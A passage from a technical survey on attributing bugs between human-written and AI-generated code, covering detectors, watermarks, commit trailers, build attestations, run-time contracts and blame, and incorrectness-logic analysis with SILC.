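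The correction assumes that the detector makes errors on GitHub code at the same rate as on the test files, but the negative results show that this is false for at least some languages. This is unsurprising, because programmers' habits and tools have changed since 2010, and the human test files can't include any TypeScript, which Microsoft released only in 2012. The false-positive rate also seems to vary a lot between projects. In the ten repositories where the detector flagged the smallest share of files, it flagged about 4% on average, so it can't have wrongly flagged 29% of the human files there.

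The corrected figure of 39% for TypeScript is therefore no more reliable than the others. Nobody has checked how often the detector wrongly flags human-written TypeScript. If the rate is 45%, almost none of the TypeScript was generated. Wang and colleagues also put AI's contribution at 60% to 68% throughout 2022, although ChatGPT came out only in November of that year, which suggests many false alarms. The survey doesn't establish how much of the code in these projects came from models.

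Its findings about vulnerabilities have the same problem. The detector attributed less than 25% of introduced vulnerabilities to AI, but it would be expected to flag 28.6% even if people had introduced them all. Wang and colleagues also reported that AI's share of introduced vulnerabilities was larger than its share of fixes in every language, by 0.4 percentage points for Rust and 7.6 for C#. Yet in their analysis over time, AI's share of fixes was the larger one for most of the period, which is hard to reconcile with the results by language.

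The detector attributed some types of flaw to AI especially often, including 50.7% of cases in one class of badly escaped output and 43.1% in one class of weak cryptography. AI-attributed flaws were about as severe as human ones, with a median score of 7.0 out of 10 against 7.1, but attackers could reach a larger share of them over a network (86.8% against 80.8%). Models may tend to make these mistakes. The detector may also label web code as AI-written more often, as its high rates for TypeScript and C# suggest, and web code is naturally exposed to networks.

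### Watermarks

The company that runs a model could mark code as the model writes it. At each step, a model usually has several reasonable next tokens. The system can use a secret key to sort them into two groups, then slightly raise the odds of one group. Anyone with the key can later count the favored tokens. In a long enough text, a large surplus of them is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Code leaves less room for a watermark than prose does. After `malloc(strlen(u->name)` in the earlier `copy_name` example, nearly every continuation except `+ 1)` is a bug. *RoCoMark* (2026) describes this as a basic conflict between adding a watermark and keeping the code valid. Names and layout can vary most freely, but they are also the easiest to change afterward. If a user asks another model to rewrite marked code, the provider that marked it may no longer be able to find the mark.

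*Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (2026) tests this attack on Python code. When GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote the code, 32.8% of the watermarks survived, mainly because the model kept some variable names. Stronger models replaced names and structures throughout, and fewer watermarks survived.

Newer watermarks survive editing better. *SynMark* (2026) reports recovering its hidden message more often than earlier methods do after somebody renames variables or restructures the code. The detector in *SWaRL* (2026) still ranked marked code above unmarked code 82% to 88% of the time on one set of problems after models rewrote the code. But those models had only 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, and anyone who wants to remove a watermark today can use a far more capable model.

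A watermark also depends on the provider's cooperation. People who run a downloadable model on their own machines can leave the watermark out. Law could require commercial providers to add one, but the EU has decided against this for code. A December 2025 draft of its code of practice on AI-generated content, reproduced in Diritto Bancario's *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza* (2025), listed the marking of software as an open question. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the European Commission's final guidelines exempt source code from the AI Act's marking duty. PPC Land (2026) reports that these guidelines are dated 20 July 2026.

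### Records made by the tool

*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes the usual ways coding agents can record their own work. Some agents commit under their own accounts. More often, the commit carries the developer's name and the agent adds a trailer, a line at the end of the commit message such as "Co-authored-by: Claude".

A search for only one of these marks will miss most of the agents' work. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories and found 850,157 Claude Code commits up to October 2025. A search for commits with Anthropic's account as the author would have found 3.3% of them. In the paper's December 2024 data, 92,276 projects had a configuration file for GitHub Copilot, but fewer than 0.5% of commits showed any trace of it. Cursor, a code editor with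 a built-in agent, left no marks in commits.

Users can also switch the marks off. According to Horikawa and colleagues, Claude Code lets users replace its attribution with any text, and Cursor lets them disable its trailer. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) surveyed 22,854 popular repositories and found that their rules for commit messages more often forbid crediting an AI than require it.

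Even people who want a complete record can fail to keep one. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a mathematics project whose members audited their own commit history. Of 2,778 commits, 788 (28.4%) were marked as involving an agent. Early in the project, agents committed through the developers' own accounts without a trailer to identify them, so the true share is higher, but nobody can calculate it from the history.

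A trailer is therefore decent evidence that a model was involved, but we can infer almost nothing from its absence. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, but the contributor said that AI had only helped with autocompletion. The commits had no agent signature, and nothing else in the record could settle the dispute.

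Trailers also apply to whole commits, while *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft standard from the company that makes the Cursor editor, records origin line by line. Each record names a file, a range of lines and a version of the project, and labels the range "human", "ai", "mixed" or "unknown". It can also name the model and link to the conversation that produced the code. A record can include a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text, so that a tool can recognize the same lines after they move.

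The format has no field for a signature, so a record is only as trustworthy as whoever wrote it. The standard also doesn't specify how records are stored. One implementation, PyPI's *agent-trace CLI*, shares records through Git notes, which are comments attached to commits. Git doesn't fetch these by default, so somebody who downloads a project may never see them. In April 2026 the consultancy Thoughtworks placed the standard in its "Assess" category and noted early interest from teams that wanted better traceability (*Agent Trace*, 2026).

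### What happens to a label

Suppose an agent writes `copy_name` on lines 10 to 14 of a file. It adds a trailer to the commit and makes an Agent Trace record that labels those lines "ai".

A colleague then adds the missing `malloc` check:

```c
char *copy_name(const struct user *u) {
    char *buf = malloc(strlen(u->name) + 1);
    if (buf == NULL) return NULL;       /* added by a person */
    strcpy(buf, u->name);
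    return buf;
}
```

The command `git blame`, which lists the last commit to change each line, now shows the agent's commit for five lines and the colleague's for one. The function should now be labeled "mixed", but that happens only if the colleague's tools record the edit. The old hash no longer matches because the text has changed. Edits like this are common. In one study that Horikawa and colleagues cite, 45.1% of merged pull requests from Claude Code had needed further changes.

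Next, a developer pastes the function into another project. There, `git blame` shows the developer's name, and the trailer stays in the first project. A hash of the latest version could still identify an exact copy, but only if someone has the original record and searches for it. Just renaming `buf` would break the match.

In the first project, a maintainer squashes the pull request, which combines all its commits into one. If the new commit message keeps the agent's trailer, the trailer also covers the colleague's line. If the message omits it, the main history no longer shows that an agent was involved. The Agent Trace record points to a commit that is no longer in that history, and Cursor leaves implementers to decide what should happen after a merge. Squashing also affects research. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) began with 7.8 million commits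 bearing Claude's trailer and discarded 1.6 million that had no author account, mostly from bots or left over from squashing.

### Building origin into the tools

Wang and colleagues argue that programming tools should keep track of origin after a merge. One of their suggestions is to treat generated code as a taint source. Taint analysis marks data from an untrusted source, such as a web form, and follows it through the program. It raises an alarm if the data reaches a sensitive operation without passing a check. They also suggest making the trust level of the code's origin a property of a type or a module, so that a compiler could enforce it. They did not build either one. In C, a type-level version might look like this, with an invented keyword:

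```c
generated char *s = copy_name(u);   /* the type records the origin */
puts(s);                            /* rejected: nothing has checked s */
```

This would stop a program from relying on a wrong result without checking it. It would not help with the original bug in `copy_name`, which crashes the program before the function returns a result. For memory safety, a tool has to examine or confine the generated code itself.

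Either version also needs correct labels. Labelling human-written code as generated adds an unnecessary check, but failing to label generated code lets it through as trusted. If the labels came from Wang and colleagues' detector, about 28% of generated files would get through this way, even if it were as accurate as it was on its test set. A project could instead treat all code as generated unless there is good evidence that a person wrote it. That is safer, but such evidence is rare for new code, so the project would be checking nearly everything.

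### What a build attestation covers

Supply-chain tools already give users signed information about where software came from, but this information describes how the software was produced rather than whether a person or a machine wrote the code. An attestation is a signed statement about how somebody produced or tested a software artifact, such as an installable package. The in-toto framework provides a general format for these statements, and SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines what a statement about a build should contain. Enyedi (2026) explains in *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* that such a statement identifies the service that built the artifact, the build instructions and settings, and the exact dependencies.

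With this information, a user can detect that somebody replaced a package after the build, but still has to trust the build service. In the SolarWinds attack, which Enyedi discusses, intruders put malicious code into updates that about 18,000 organizations downloaded through a trusted, signed channel.

Ron and Monperrus (2026), in *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation*, reduce the need for that trust. They run a compiler inside a system that produces a cryptographic proof of every step. Anyone can then confirm, without repeating the build, that a particular compiler turned particular source code into a particular output. The method worked on all 252 C files tested and blocked every attempt to substitute the source, the compiler or the output. The prototype uses a small compiler written for teaching, so it is still far from ordinary builds.

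Even a perfect guarantee of this kind doesn't show whether the source code is safe. If `copy_name` has a bug, the attestation shows that the bug came from the stated repository and that nobody tampered with the code on the way. Build provenance also doesn't show whether a person or a model wrote the source code, because it starts from that code.

### Evidence of behavior and human certification

Jandali, Sheybani and colleagues (2026), in *Preflight*, add evidence about what a package does when a particular program uses it. Their tool, for Python, works as follows:

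1. It reads the program to find which functions it uses from each package.
2. A language model writes a short test script that calls those functions. A fixed set of rules rejects scripts that leave any out.
3. The script runs in a sandbox, which records network connections, files written, programs started and attempts to read secrets.
4. Where a suitable earlier version of the package exists, the tool runs the same script on it and looks for behavior that is new.
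5. It signs a certificate in the in-toto format. A separate checker lets the program run only if the verdict is clean and neither the program nor its list of dependencies has changed.

Jandali and colleagues tested Preflight on four real attacks. In one, a compromised release of LiteLLM, a package for calling language models, had malicious code in its proxy server. Preflight judged the release malicious for a program that used the proxy and clean for a program that used only the client. It judged the other three compromised packages malicious. For two of the attacks, the researchers also tried only importing the package, which revealed nothing. Preflight judged all 100 harmless packages in the test clean, but with a sample of that size, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%.

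One of the four malicious verdicts is doubtful. The package DurableTask had no suitable earlier version to compare with, and its verdict rested on three network addresses, two of which belonged to the sandbox. Under Preflight's rules, the third address alone would have made the package only "suspicious".

A clean verdict also covers only the behavior that the script triggered, so malware that waits for a certain date or an unusual input could pass. Preflight isn't designed to find ordinary vulnerabilities either, so a package containing the flawed `copy_name` would probably get a clean verdict. Despite these limits, Preflight gives users information that build provenance can't, and it works the same way whether a person or a model wrote the package.

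Enyedi proposes relying on human judgment instead. A Human-Certified Module Repository would be a library of reusable components that people have reviewed for security, each with build provenance and a precise description of its interface. Developers and AI agents would assemble software only from these components. The closest existing example in Enyedi's comparison is Azure Verified Modules, Microsoft's collection of components for setting up cloud services. He rates it as strong on certification but only partial on provenance. A certified module could contain generated code, as long as a person has vouched for it.

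Enyedi's repository is still a design. Enyedi lists certification at scale as an unsolved problem, and it may be the main one. At the company that He and colleagues studied, reviewers were already falling behind the volume of generated code. Certification makes the most sense for components that thousands of projects share, because one careful review serves them all, and much less sense for the code that an agent writes to connect those components in a single project.

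That connecting code can also misuse a certified component. A reviewer might reasonably approve the corrected `copy_name` on the condition that callers never pass it a null pointer. If an agent then writes a caller that does, the program crashes inside the certified function, although the mistake is in the caller. The fault can be assigned correctly only if someone has written down that condition in a form a tool can check.

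## How do contracts decide which side is at fault?

A contract is a specification at an interface, usually with a precondition and a postcondition. The reviewer's condition that callers never pass `copy_name` a null pointer is a precondition. A contract system checks preconditions and postconditions while the program runs. If a check fails, the system stops the program and reports which component broke its obligation. Researchers call this verdict blame.

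For simple functions, the caller is at fault if the precondition fails, and the called function is at fault if the postcondition fails. For example, a contract might require a function's input to be an integer above 9 and its output to be an integer from 0 to 99. If the function receives 5, the system blames the caller. If it receives 12 and returns 120, the system blames the function. *Contracts and Effects* (Moy, 2025) identifies Eiffel as the first programming language to give enforceable contracts of this kind a central place.

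### When the argument is a function

Programs also pass functions to other functions. A sorting routine takes a function that compares two items, and a web server takes a function to run for each request. Findler and Felleisen (2002), in *Contracts for Higher-Order Functions*, showed that the simple rule breaks down here. Their example is a function `g` with this contract:

```
g : (integer above 9 → integer from 0 to 99) → integer from 0 to 99
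```

`g` takes a function, `f`, as its argument. `g` may call `f` only with integers above 9. Both functions must return an integer from 0 to 99.

When a program calls `g(f)`, the system can't yet determine whether `f` meets its part of the contract. No algorithm can decide this for every function by reading its code, and the answer may depend on a file or a global variable that changes later. Watching what `g` does with `f` isn't enough either, because `g` may store `f` or pass it to other code.

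Findler and Felleisen's solution is to wait. The system wraps `f` in a small function that checks each number on its way in and each result on its way out. In Python, their wrapper would look roughly like this:

```python
def wrap(contract, value, supplier, receiver):
    if is_simple(contract):                     # such as "above 9"
        if contract(value):
            return value
        raise Blame(supplier)
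    arg_contract, result_contract = contract    # a function contract
    def checked(arg):
        arg = wrap(arg_contract, arg, receiver, supplier)   # names swap
        return wrap(result_contract, value(arg), supplier, receiver)
    return checked
```

A failed check always blames the supplier, the side that provided the value. Arguments travel in the opposite direction from results, so the supplier and receiver swap roles for an argument. If the main program calls `g(f)`, the main program supplies `f`. When `g` then calls `f` with a number, the roles swap again, so `g` supplies that number.

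Under what Findler and Felleisen call the even-odd rule, responsibility for each simple condition in a contract depends on how many arrows have that condition somewhere on their left side. The function with the contract is responsible if the number is even, and its caller is responsible if the number is odd.

| Condition | Arrows to its right that count | Responsible party |
|---|---|---|
| The number `g` passes to `f` is above 9 | 2 | `g` |
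| The result of `f` is from 0 to 99 | 1 | the caller of `g` |
| The result of `g` is from 0 to 99 | 0 | `g` |

### A crash on the wrong side

Suppose a person wrote `g` and a model wrote `f`. In Findler and Felleisen's first case, `g` calls `f` with 0:

```python
def g(f):                    # human-written
    return f(0)

def f(n):                    # generated
    return 100 // n
```

Without contracts, Python reports a division by zero, and the error report ends in the generated function, `f`. A developer might well ask the model to fix `f`, even though `f` works for every number above 9 and `g` should not have passed it 0. With the contract in place, the program stops before `f` runs, and the system blames `g`.

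In their second case, `g` correctly calls `f` with 10, but `f` returns −10:

```python
def g(f):                    # human-written
    return math.isqrt(f(10)) # whole-number square root

def f(n):                    # generated
    return -n
```

This time the program crashes in the human-written function, which tries to take the square root of a negative number. With the contract, the check fails when `f` returns −10, and the system blames the caller of `g` for supplying the bad function.

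That blame falls on the caller, not on `f`. If a person wrote the call `g(f)` in the same module as the generated function, blaming the module covers both the call and the function. Findler and Felleisen's formal model treats every definition as a separate party, but their implementation in DrScheme, a programming environment, assigned blame to whole modules. To blame the generated function specifically, a project would have to give `f` its own contract. The result −10 would then violate that contract first.

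Generated functions often sit inside a file that a person wrote. In *Nested and Dynamic Contract Boundaries*, Strickland and Felleisen describe contract regions, which put a boundary around a few definitions inside a module. The system checks uses of those definitions from outside the region, but not from inside it. A programmer can also protect the region from the rest of the file by putting contracts on the outside functions it uses.

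A contract system can blame a module for a fault between two regions inside it. In one example, a function `send-msg` passes 20 to an encryption function that requires a prime number. Each function has its own region, yet the system blames the module that contains them. Strickland and Felleisen reason that the module let one region's function reach the other. If an agent wrote both functions in a person's file, the person's module would get the blame unless `send-msg` also had a contract on the functions it takes from outside.

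A long time can pass before a contract is checked. DrScheme's plug-ins registered functions that each drew a panel for the preferences window, and DrScheme called them only when a user opened it. A faulty plug-in could therefore load without error and cause a failure much later in DrScheme's own code. To blame the plug-in, the system had to record which plug-in had registered the function.

### What makes blame correct

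A contract system could follow a consistent rule and still blame the wrong party. *Correct Blame for Contracts* (Dimoulas, Findler and colleagues, 2011) proposes that a system should blame a party only if that party controlled the flow of the offending value into the check that failed. To make this precise, the paper gives every value an owner and updates the owner as the value moves between components. Blame is correct if, at every check, the party that a failure would blame both owns the value and is responsible for the condition.

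The test matters most for dependent contracts, which relate a function's result to its argument. For example, a contract for a square-root function might require the square of the result to be within 0.01 of the argument. If the argument is a function, the contract may need to call it, and the contract's own code can then make a mistake. One of Dimoulas and colleagues' examples, rewritten in Python, is:

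```python
# Contract on server:
#   f takes positive numbers and returns positive numbers
#   afterward, f(0) > -1 must hold

def server(f):
    return f(42)

server(lambda x: x)          # the client's call
```

The server passes 42, which is positive. The client's function returns whatever it receives, so it turns positive numbers into positive numbers. The only mistake is in the contract, which calls `f` with 0. Three sets of rules treat this program differently:

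| Rules | Is `f` protected inside the contract? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lax | No | The program returns 42 |
| Picky | Yes | The system blames the server |
| Indy | Yes | The system blames the contract |

Picky wrongly blames the server, which never passed 0 to anything. The contract's copy of `f` carries the same two names as the server's copy, so the system attributes the contract's call to the server. In a second example, the same faulty condition leads picky to blame the client. Indy, short for "independent", treats the contract as a third party with its own name.

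Dimoulas and colleagues proved that lax and indy always blame the correct side and that picky sometimes does not. Indy stops exactly the same programs as picky, so it improves blame without reducing detection. Lax avoids false blame only by skipping the checks that could cause it, which makes sense if everyone trusts the contract.

Trusting a contract to be correct is harder to justify when a model wrote it. Indy seems the right choice there because it can blame the contract itself. Otherwise, a mistake in a generated contract would count against a component that did nothing wrong. The project would also need to give the contract its own name so that blame can be assigned to it. Racket supports indy, but it normally treats a contract on a module's exports as part of that module.

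Correct blame is still a modest guarantee, because a component that receives a bad value without a check and passes it on will be blamed even if the bug is elsewhere. Experiments are needed to determine whether blame helps programmers find the bug. Blame also depends on the contract being right, and an error message in later work by the same group ends with a reminder of that assumption.

### The more precisely typed side

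Types are a limited kind of contract. Some languages let typed and untyped code run together and use casts to check the values that pass between them. Wadler and Findler, in *Well-Typed Programs Can't Be Blamed* (2009), proved that when such a cast fails, the fault never lies with the more precisely typed side.

A cast can fail because of the code inside it (positive blame) or the code around it (negative blame). "Well-Typed Programs Can't Be Blamed" shows that a cast to a more precise type can produce only positive blame and a cast to a less precise type only negative blame, so in both cases the less precisely typed side is at fault.

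In one of their examples, a typed function adds 1 to an integer, and untyped code applies it to `true`. The system blames the untyped code whether the cast surrounds that code or the typed function. The result also covers fully typed code, because some types are more precise than others. In another example, a function from integers to integers subtracts 2, and a cast lets other code use it as a function on natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). Applied twice to 3, it produces 1 and then −1. The system blames the subtracting function, whose type did not exclude negative numbers.

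For a mixed codebase, the theorem implies that a person's fully typed module can't be blamed for type errors at its boundary with untyped generated code. Blame depends on which side is typed, regardless of who wrote it, so if an agent writes a fully typed module next to a person's untyped scripts, only the scripts can be blamed for these errors.

The theorem does not imply that typed code is correct. A function with the type "integer to integer" can return the wrong price without violating its type. The type may also be wrong. Suppose callers have always been able to omit a discount by passing Python's empty value, `None`, and an agent then annotates the discount as an integer. A cast would blame the callers, although their code worked before and the agent introduced the mistake.

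The result also requires a sound type checker and run-time casts at the boundary. Python ignores type annotations at run time, and TypeScript removes them during compilation. In those languages, a value of the wrong type can travel deep into typed code before anything fails, and the crash may then occur on the side that would not be at fault under the theorem.

### The cost of checking

Contracts check only the executions that happen, so they miss the same errors as tests unless they stay on in production. Leaving them on can add a lot of overhead. Greenberg (2016) explains in *Space-Efficient Latent Contracts* that the usual implementation puts no limit on how many wrappers can accumulate around one function.

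Wrappers can also change how much memory a program needs. Greenberg's example has two functions, `odd` and `even`, that call each other with ever smaller numbers until they reach zero. In a language that reuses memory for such calls, the pair needs the same amount of memory for any starting number. Once `odd` has a contract on its result, each call to it must wait to check that result. If the starting number is 5, three checks are waiting when the program reaches zero, and the number of waiting checks grows with the starting number. Greenberg's alternative method limits the memory that contracts use, but he can't guarantee a limit for dependent contracts.

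Moy measured the running time of nine Racket programs with contracts that track events across several calls. He first replaced every condition with one that always succeeds, and found that the contract machinery alone added between 1% and 17% to the running time. Checking the actual conditions sometimes added much more. A program that analyzes code slowed from 83 to 87 milliseconds with the trivial condition and to 274 with the real one, whereas a board-game tournament slowed by only about 1% in total. A project can therefore probably use contracts at its boundaries without slowing down much, as long as the conditions are quick to check.

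### State that changes after the check

Checking a value once does little to guarantee that it stays valid. A contract system might confirm that a record holds a valid name when the record is passed to `copy_name`, but another part of the program could erase the name a moment later. The dissertation *Scaling contracts to realistic languages* listed monitoring data that can change as one of two major gaps in the contract systems of its time, and proposed contracts to fill it.

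Strickland and Felleisen's regions offer a partial remedy by also checking assignments, so they blame outside code that assigns a bad value to a protected variable. Findler and Felleisen offered another partial remedy in a contract for DrScheme's preferences window. The contract copied the list of panels before a plug-in ran and compared the copy with the list afterward, which caught plug-ins that removed another plug-in's panel.

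Some errors involve no single bad value. In a use-after-free, the call to `free` and the later use may each look fine alone. *Trace contracts* (Moy and Felleisen, 2023) introduced contracts that apply to the sequence of values passing through several calls. Such a contract can require a program to check whether a list has another item before taking one. In a first-year university course that Moy describes, students with one earlier semester of programming used a simplified version to write memory-safety rules for a toy memory allocator.

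Ordinary contracts also do not check side effects. *Effectful Software Contracts* (Moy, Dimoulas and Felleisen, 2024) gives the example of a function that creates encryption keys and takes another function to generate two secret prime numbers. A contract can require both numbers to be prime, but a generator that returns two primes and also writes one to a file would still satisfy it.

In one system, code can't write to a file or draw a random number directly. It has to send a request to a separate piece of code, called a handler, which carries it out. A contract can inspect each request, so one on a prime number generator can allow requests for random numbers and reject everything else. If the generator tries to write to a file, the attempt fails and the system blames the generator. If the handler leaks the random numbers, the system does not blame the generator, because the generator does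 not control the handler. Another contract lets a function change only one particular variable.

Contracts that keep counts or write logs have side effects, which could interfere with the program. Moy and colleagues proved that a contract in their system can affect a program only by stopping it with an error, and that blame is correct. In his dissertation, Moy found that indy checks an argument once for the contract and once for the function, so a contract that counts arguments would count each one twice. He fixed this by running the check once and then making a separate wrapper for each party.

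These guarantees depend on a language in which code has no other way to cause side effects, whereas ordinary Python and C programs can call the operating system directly. Moy and colleagues caution that contracts alone can enforce safety properties but not security, so they are a better defense against a model that makes mistakes than against an attacker who controls one.

### Contracts that models write

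Few programs have detailed contracts, mostly because people have to write them. Researchers now ask language models to write them instead. *DeCon* (Yu, 2025) tested an early version of this idea on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. Four models wrote test assertions, each giving the expected output for a particular input. More than 62% of these assertions were wrong, meaning a known correct solution failed them.

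Yu then had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write postconditions for the same problems. He discarded any postcondition that conflicted with the examples in the problem statement and used the rest to screen the assertions. GPT-3.5's postconditions caught 63% of the wrong assertions, and GPT-4's caught 65.5%. This may have helped because stating a property of the right answer is often easier than working out the answer. However, the finished code improved only slightly, with the models solving problems on the first attempt 4% more often. Both models are now old, and the experiment measured error detection rather than which side was at fault.

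A model can also write a contract that is true but too weak. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) gives the example of a sorting function whose postcondition requires only that the output have the same length as the input. A function that sorts in the wrong order would pass, so the system would have no basis for blaming it. If the wrong order caused a failure later, the system could blame another component.

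What the model reads before it writes the contract also matters. *SpecPylot* (2026) describes a tool that gives a model an existing Python program and then checks whether the resulting contract is consistent with what the program does. This helps document working code, but for the faulty `f` above, a contract that requires a negative result would pass the check. *Better Specifications, Better Code* (2026) instead has a model write the contract from the task description before any code exists. A model then compares the contract with the task, without seeing or running an implementation. This makes the contract somewhat independent of the code, although a model that misunderstands the task may make the same mistake in both.

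The program has to check the contract's conditions, because stating them in a prompt does not enforce them. For programs that call a model while they run, *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) distinguishes conditions that appear only in the prompt from those that the program checks. A condition in the prompt fails whenever the model makes a mistake or follows an attacker's text, while one that the program checks fails only if the check has a bug.

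A missing precondition can reverse the verdict about which side is at fault. *Agentic Model Checking* (2026) examines `read_u32`, a C function adapted from VibeOS, an AI-generated operating system. The function reads four bytes from an address without checking that they are there. An agent first proposes the precondition that the address is not null. A solver then looks for inputs that satisfy this precondition but still cause an error, and the agent uses them to refine its proposal. The function actually needs four readable bytes at the address, and the tool also checks whether callers in the project ensure this.

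Suppose a caller passes the address of a two-byte buffer. Under the first precondition, the caller has met every requirement, so `read_u32` is at fault. Under the refined one, the caller is at fault, even though the code and the crash are the same. If a model writes the function, its caller and the contract between them, a person should at least review the contract, since it determines which of the other two needs fixing.

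## How can a program analysis assign blame between human-written and generated C code?

A program analysis can assign blame by recording which side last used each piece of memory and checking that record when it finds a bug. A run-time contract detects a failure only when it happens, and somebody has to write the contract's conditions first. A static analysis can infer many conditions about memory from the code itself.

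*Whose fault is it anyway?* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to the boundary between human-written and generated C. It presents a tool called SILC (Safe Integration of LLM-Generated Code), and calls the existing codebase the client and the generated code added to it the vendor. SILC looks for null-pointer dereferences, memory leaks and use-after-free errors that appear when the two are combined. For each error, it identifies the responsible side and writes a sanitiser, a wrapper around a call that keeps execution off the unsafe path without repairing the code inside.

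SILC extends incorrectness separation logic, a way of proving that memory bugs exist, and builds on Pulse, an analyzer from Meta that uses this logic.

### Proving that a bug is real

Traditional program logics prove the absence of bugs. They describe a set of states that includes every outcome the code can have. The set may also include outcomes that never occur, so an analyzer that finds an error in it may be raising a false alarm. Incorrectness logic works the other way round, with statements called triples:

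```
[presumption] code [exit: result]
```

A triple is valid if the code can reach every state in the result from at least one state that satisfies the presumption. The exit is `ok` if the code finishes normally and `err` if it fails. The result can leave out some of what the code does, so an analyzer may miss bugs. But any failure the result describes can happen, provided the logic models the language accurately.

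Suppose a function `f` crashes only when `n` is 7:

| Triple | Valid? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `[n = 7] f [err: n = 7]` | Yes | `f` crashes from this state |
| `[any n] f [err: n = 7]` | Yes | One of the starting states leads to the crash |
| `[any n] f [err: any n]` | No | `f` can't crash with `n` equal to 8 |

Incorrectness separation logic adds a way to describe memory. `x ↦ X` means that `x` holds the value `X`. If `X` is an address, `X ↦ V` means that the memory there holds `V`. The symbol `∗` means "and separately", so the facts on either side of it concern different pieces of memory. The frame rule therefore lets an analyzer describe only the memory a function touches and add the rest later, unchanged, to both sides of a triple.

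When a program frees the cell at `X`, the logic records `X freed` in the result instead of dropping the cell. If the triple for `free` dropped it, the frame rule would let an analyzer add the same cell, still in use, to both sides. The presumption would then describe two separate cells at one address, which is impossible, but the result would still be possible. The triple would wrongly imply that the program had reached a real state from an impossible one. With `X freed` in the result, adding the cell makes both sides impossible, because a cell can't be both freed and in use. Recording `X freed` also lets the analyzer recognize a use-after-free.

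### Inferring what a function needs

Consider a function that stores a number at an address:

```c
void set(int *x, int v) { *x = v; }
```

Pulse can analyze `set` without seeing any of its callers. At first it knows only that `x` holds some value `X` and `v` holds some value `V`. The logic has three rules for storing a number, which cover an address in use, a null address and a freed address. To apply each rule, the analyzer needs a fact about `X` that it doesn't have, so it adds that fact to the presumption. This gives three triples:

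```
[x ↦ X ∗ v ↦ V ∗ X ↦ W]     set   [ok:  x ↦ X ∗ v ↦ V ∗ X ↦ V]
[x ↦ X ∗ v ↦ V ∧ X = nil]   set   [err: x ↦ X ∗ v ↦ V ∧ X = nil]
[x ↦ X ∗ v ↦ V ∗ X freed]   set   [err: x ↦ X ∗ v ↦ V ∗ X freed]
```

The analyzer looks for the missing facts using biabduction. Given the current state `p` and the state `q` that the next instruction needs, it looks for a missing part `m` and an untouched part `f` such that `p ∗ m` matches `q ∗ f`. It then adds `m` to the function's presumption and carries `f` forward.

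Together, the three triples form a summary of `set`, which the analyzer uses at each call to `set` instead of analyzing the body again. According to *Finding Real Bugs in Big Programs with Incorrectness Logic* (Le, Raad and colleagues, 2022), analyses that work this way can check a code change in minutes, which makes them practical for reviewing pull requests.

### Latent and manifest bugs

The summary of `set` contains two errors, but few programmers would call `set` faulty. Its author probably assumed that callers would pass a valid address. Le and colleagues call an error latent if it happens only for certain inputs, and manifest if it can happen whatever the caller does. Their analyzer, Pulse-X, doesn't report a latent null-pointer error in an ordinary function. If another function always calls `set` with a null pointer, Pulse-X combines that call with the summary and reports a manifest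 bug in the caller.

Pulse-X treats an error triple as manifest if it passes four tests:

1. The presumption makes no demands on memory or on the values of inputs.
2. The result describes a possible state.
3. The error doesn't require newly allocated memory to be at a particular address.
4. Any conditions in the result can hold for every choice of inputs and newly allocated addresses.

A function that fails only when its argument is 7 doesn't pass the fourth test, so its bug is latent. Le and colleagues proved that if a complete program contains a manifest error, then either some run of the program reaches an error or the faulty function is dead code. The proof applies to their model of the language, and in practice they saw some false alarms, all involving code the analyzer couldn't examine.

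The original `copy_name`, without the added `malloc` check, has both kinds of bug. It crashes if the caller passes a null pointer, which is a latent bug. It also crashes if `malloc` returns NULL, which no caller can prevent. The second bug narrowly misses the strict definition of "manifest" because the function must first read a valid record. Meta's Pulse uses a slightly looser definition, which this bug should meet. Le and colleagues report that the looser definition reduced false alarms enough for Meta to turn on null-pointer checks for codebases with millions of lines. Developers fixed more than 80% of the reported bugs.

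As an exception to the reporting policy, Pulse-X reports leaks even when they are latent, because a caller is very rarely to blame for a leak inside another function. On a 2014-era version of OpenSSL, an encryption library, Pulse-X found 306 latent and manifest issues and reported 26 of them under this policy. The maintainers had since fixed 19 of the 26, removed the code containing 4, and left 3 unfixed. Pulse-X also found 15 new bugs in a 2021 version, all of which the maintainers fixed.

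One of the new bugs shows that proving an error doesn't determine where to fix it. An OpenSSL function called a helper, `app_malloc`, to allocate memory and used the result without checking it. Le and colleagues proposed adding a check to the function. A maintainer replied that `app_malloc` never returns NULL because it stops the program when memory runs out, but he was thinking of a different helper with the same name. After seeing the error trace, he agreed that the bug was real. The proposed check would have fixed it, but he fixed it in the helper instead, by making that one stop the program too.

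### Whoever touched it last

SILC adds two kinds of fact to the logic. `World(E, P, S)` records that the code under analysis belongs to side `E`, either client or vendor. `Blame(X, E, β, S)` records that side `E` is responsible for the resource `X`. The remaining arguments specify the kind of bug and how to sanitise it. SILC keeps separate records for each kind of bug because one piece of memory can be involved in several.

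Responsibility follows what Lin and colleagues call the "dish-washing principle": whoever touched a resource last is responsible for it. With the bug and sanitiser entries left out, the rule for a successful store is:

```
[x ↦ X ∗ X ↦ V ∗ y ↦ Y ∗ World(E) ∗ Blame(X, W)]
    store y at x
[ok: x ↦ X ∗ X ↦ Y ∗ y ↦ Y ∗ World(E) ∗ Blame(X, E)]
```

The store transfers responsibility for `X` from some side `W` to the side whose code is running. Reading or freeing memory does the same, and the side that allocates memory is responsible for it initially. The analyzer infers `Blame` facts the same way it infers facts about memory, so nobody has to write them into the program.

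Blame stays where it was when an operation fails. If vendor code crashes on a null pointer that client code supplied, the client remains responsible for the pointer. SILC separately records that the error occurred in the vendor's world. If a failure shifted the blame, the side where the program crashed would always get it, and the analysis would give a programmer little more information than a crash report does.

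The last-access rule is easy to compute, but it can give odd results. Suppose a person writes this caller:

```c
struct user *u = load_user("ada");  /* client allocates a record */
char *s = copy_name(u);             /* vendor only reads it */
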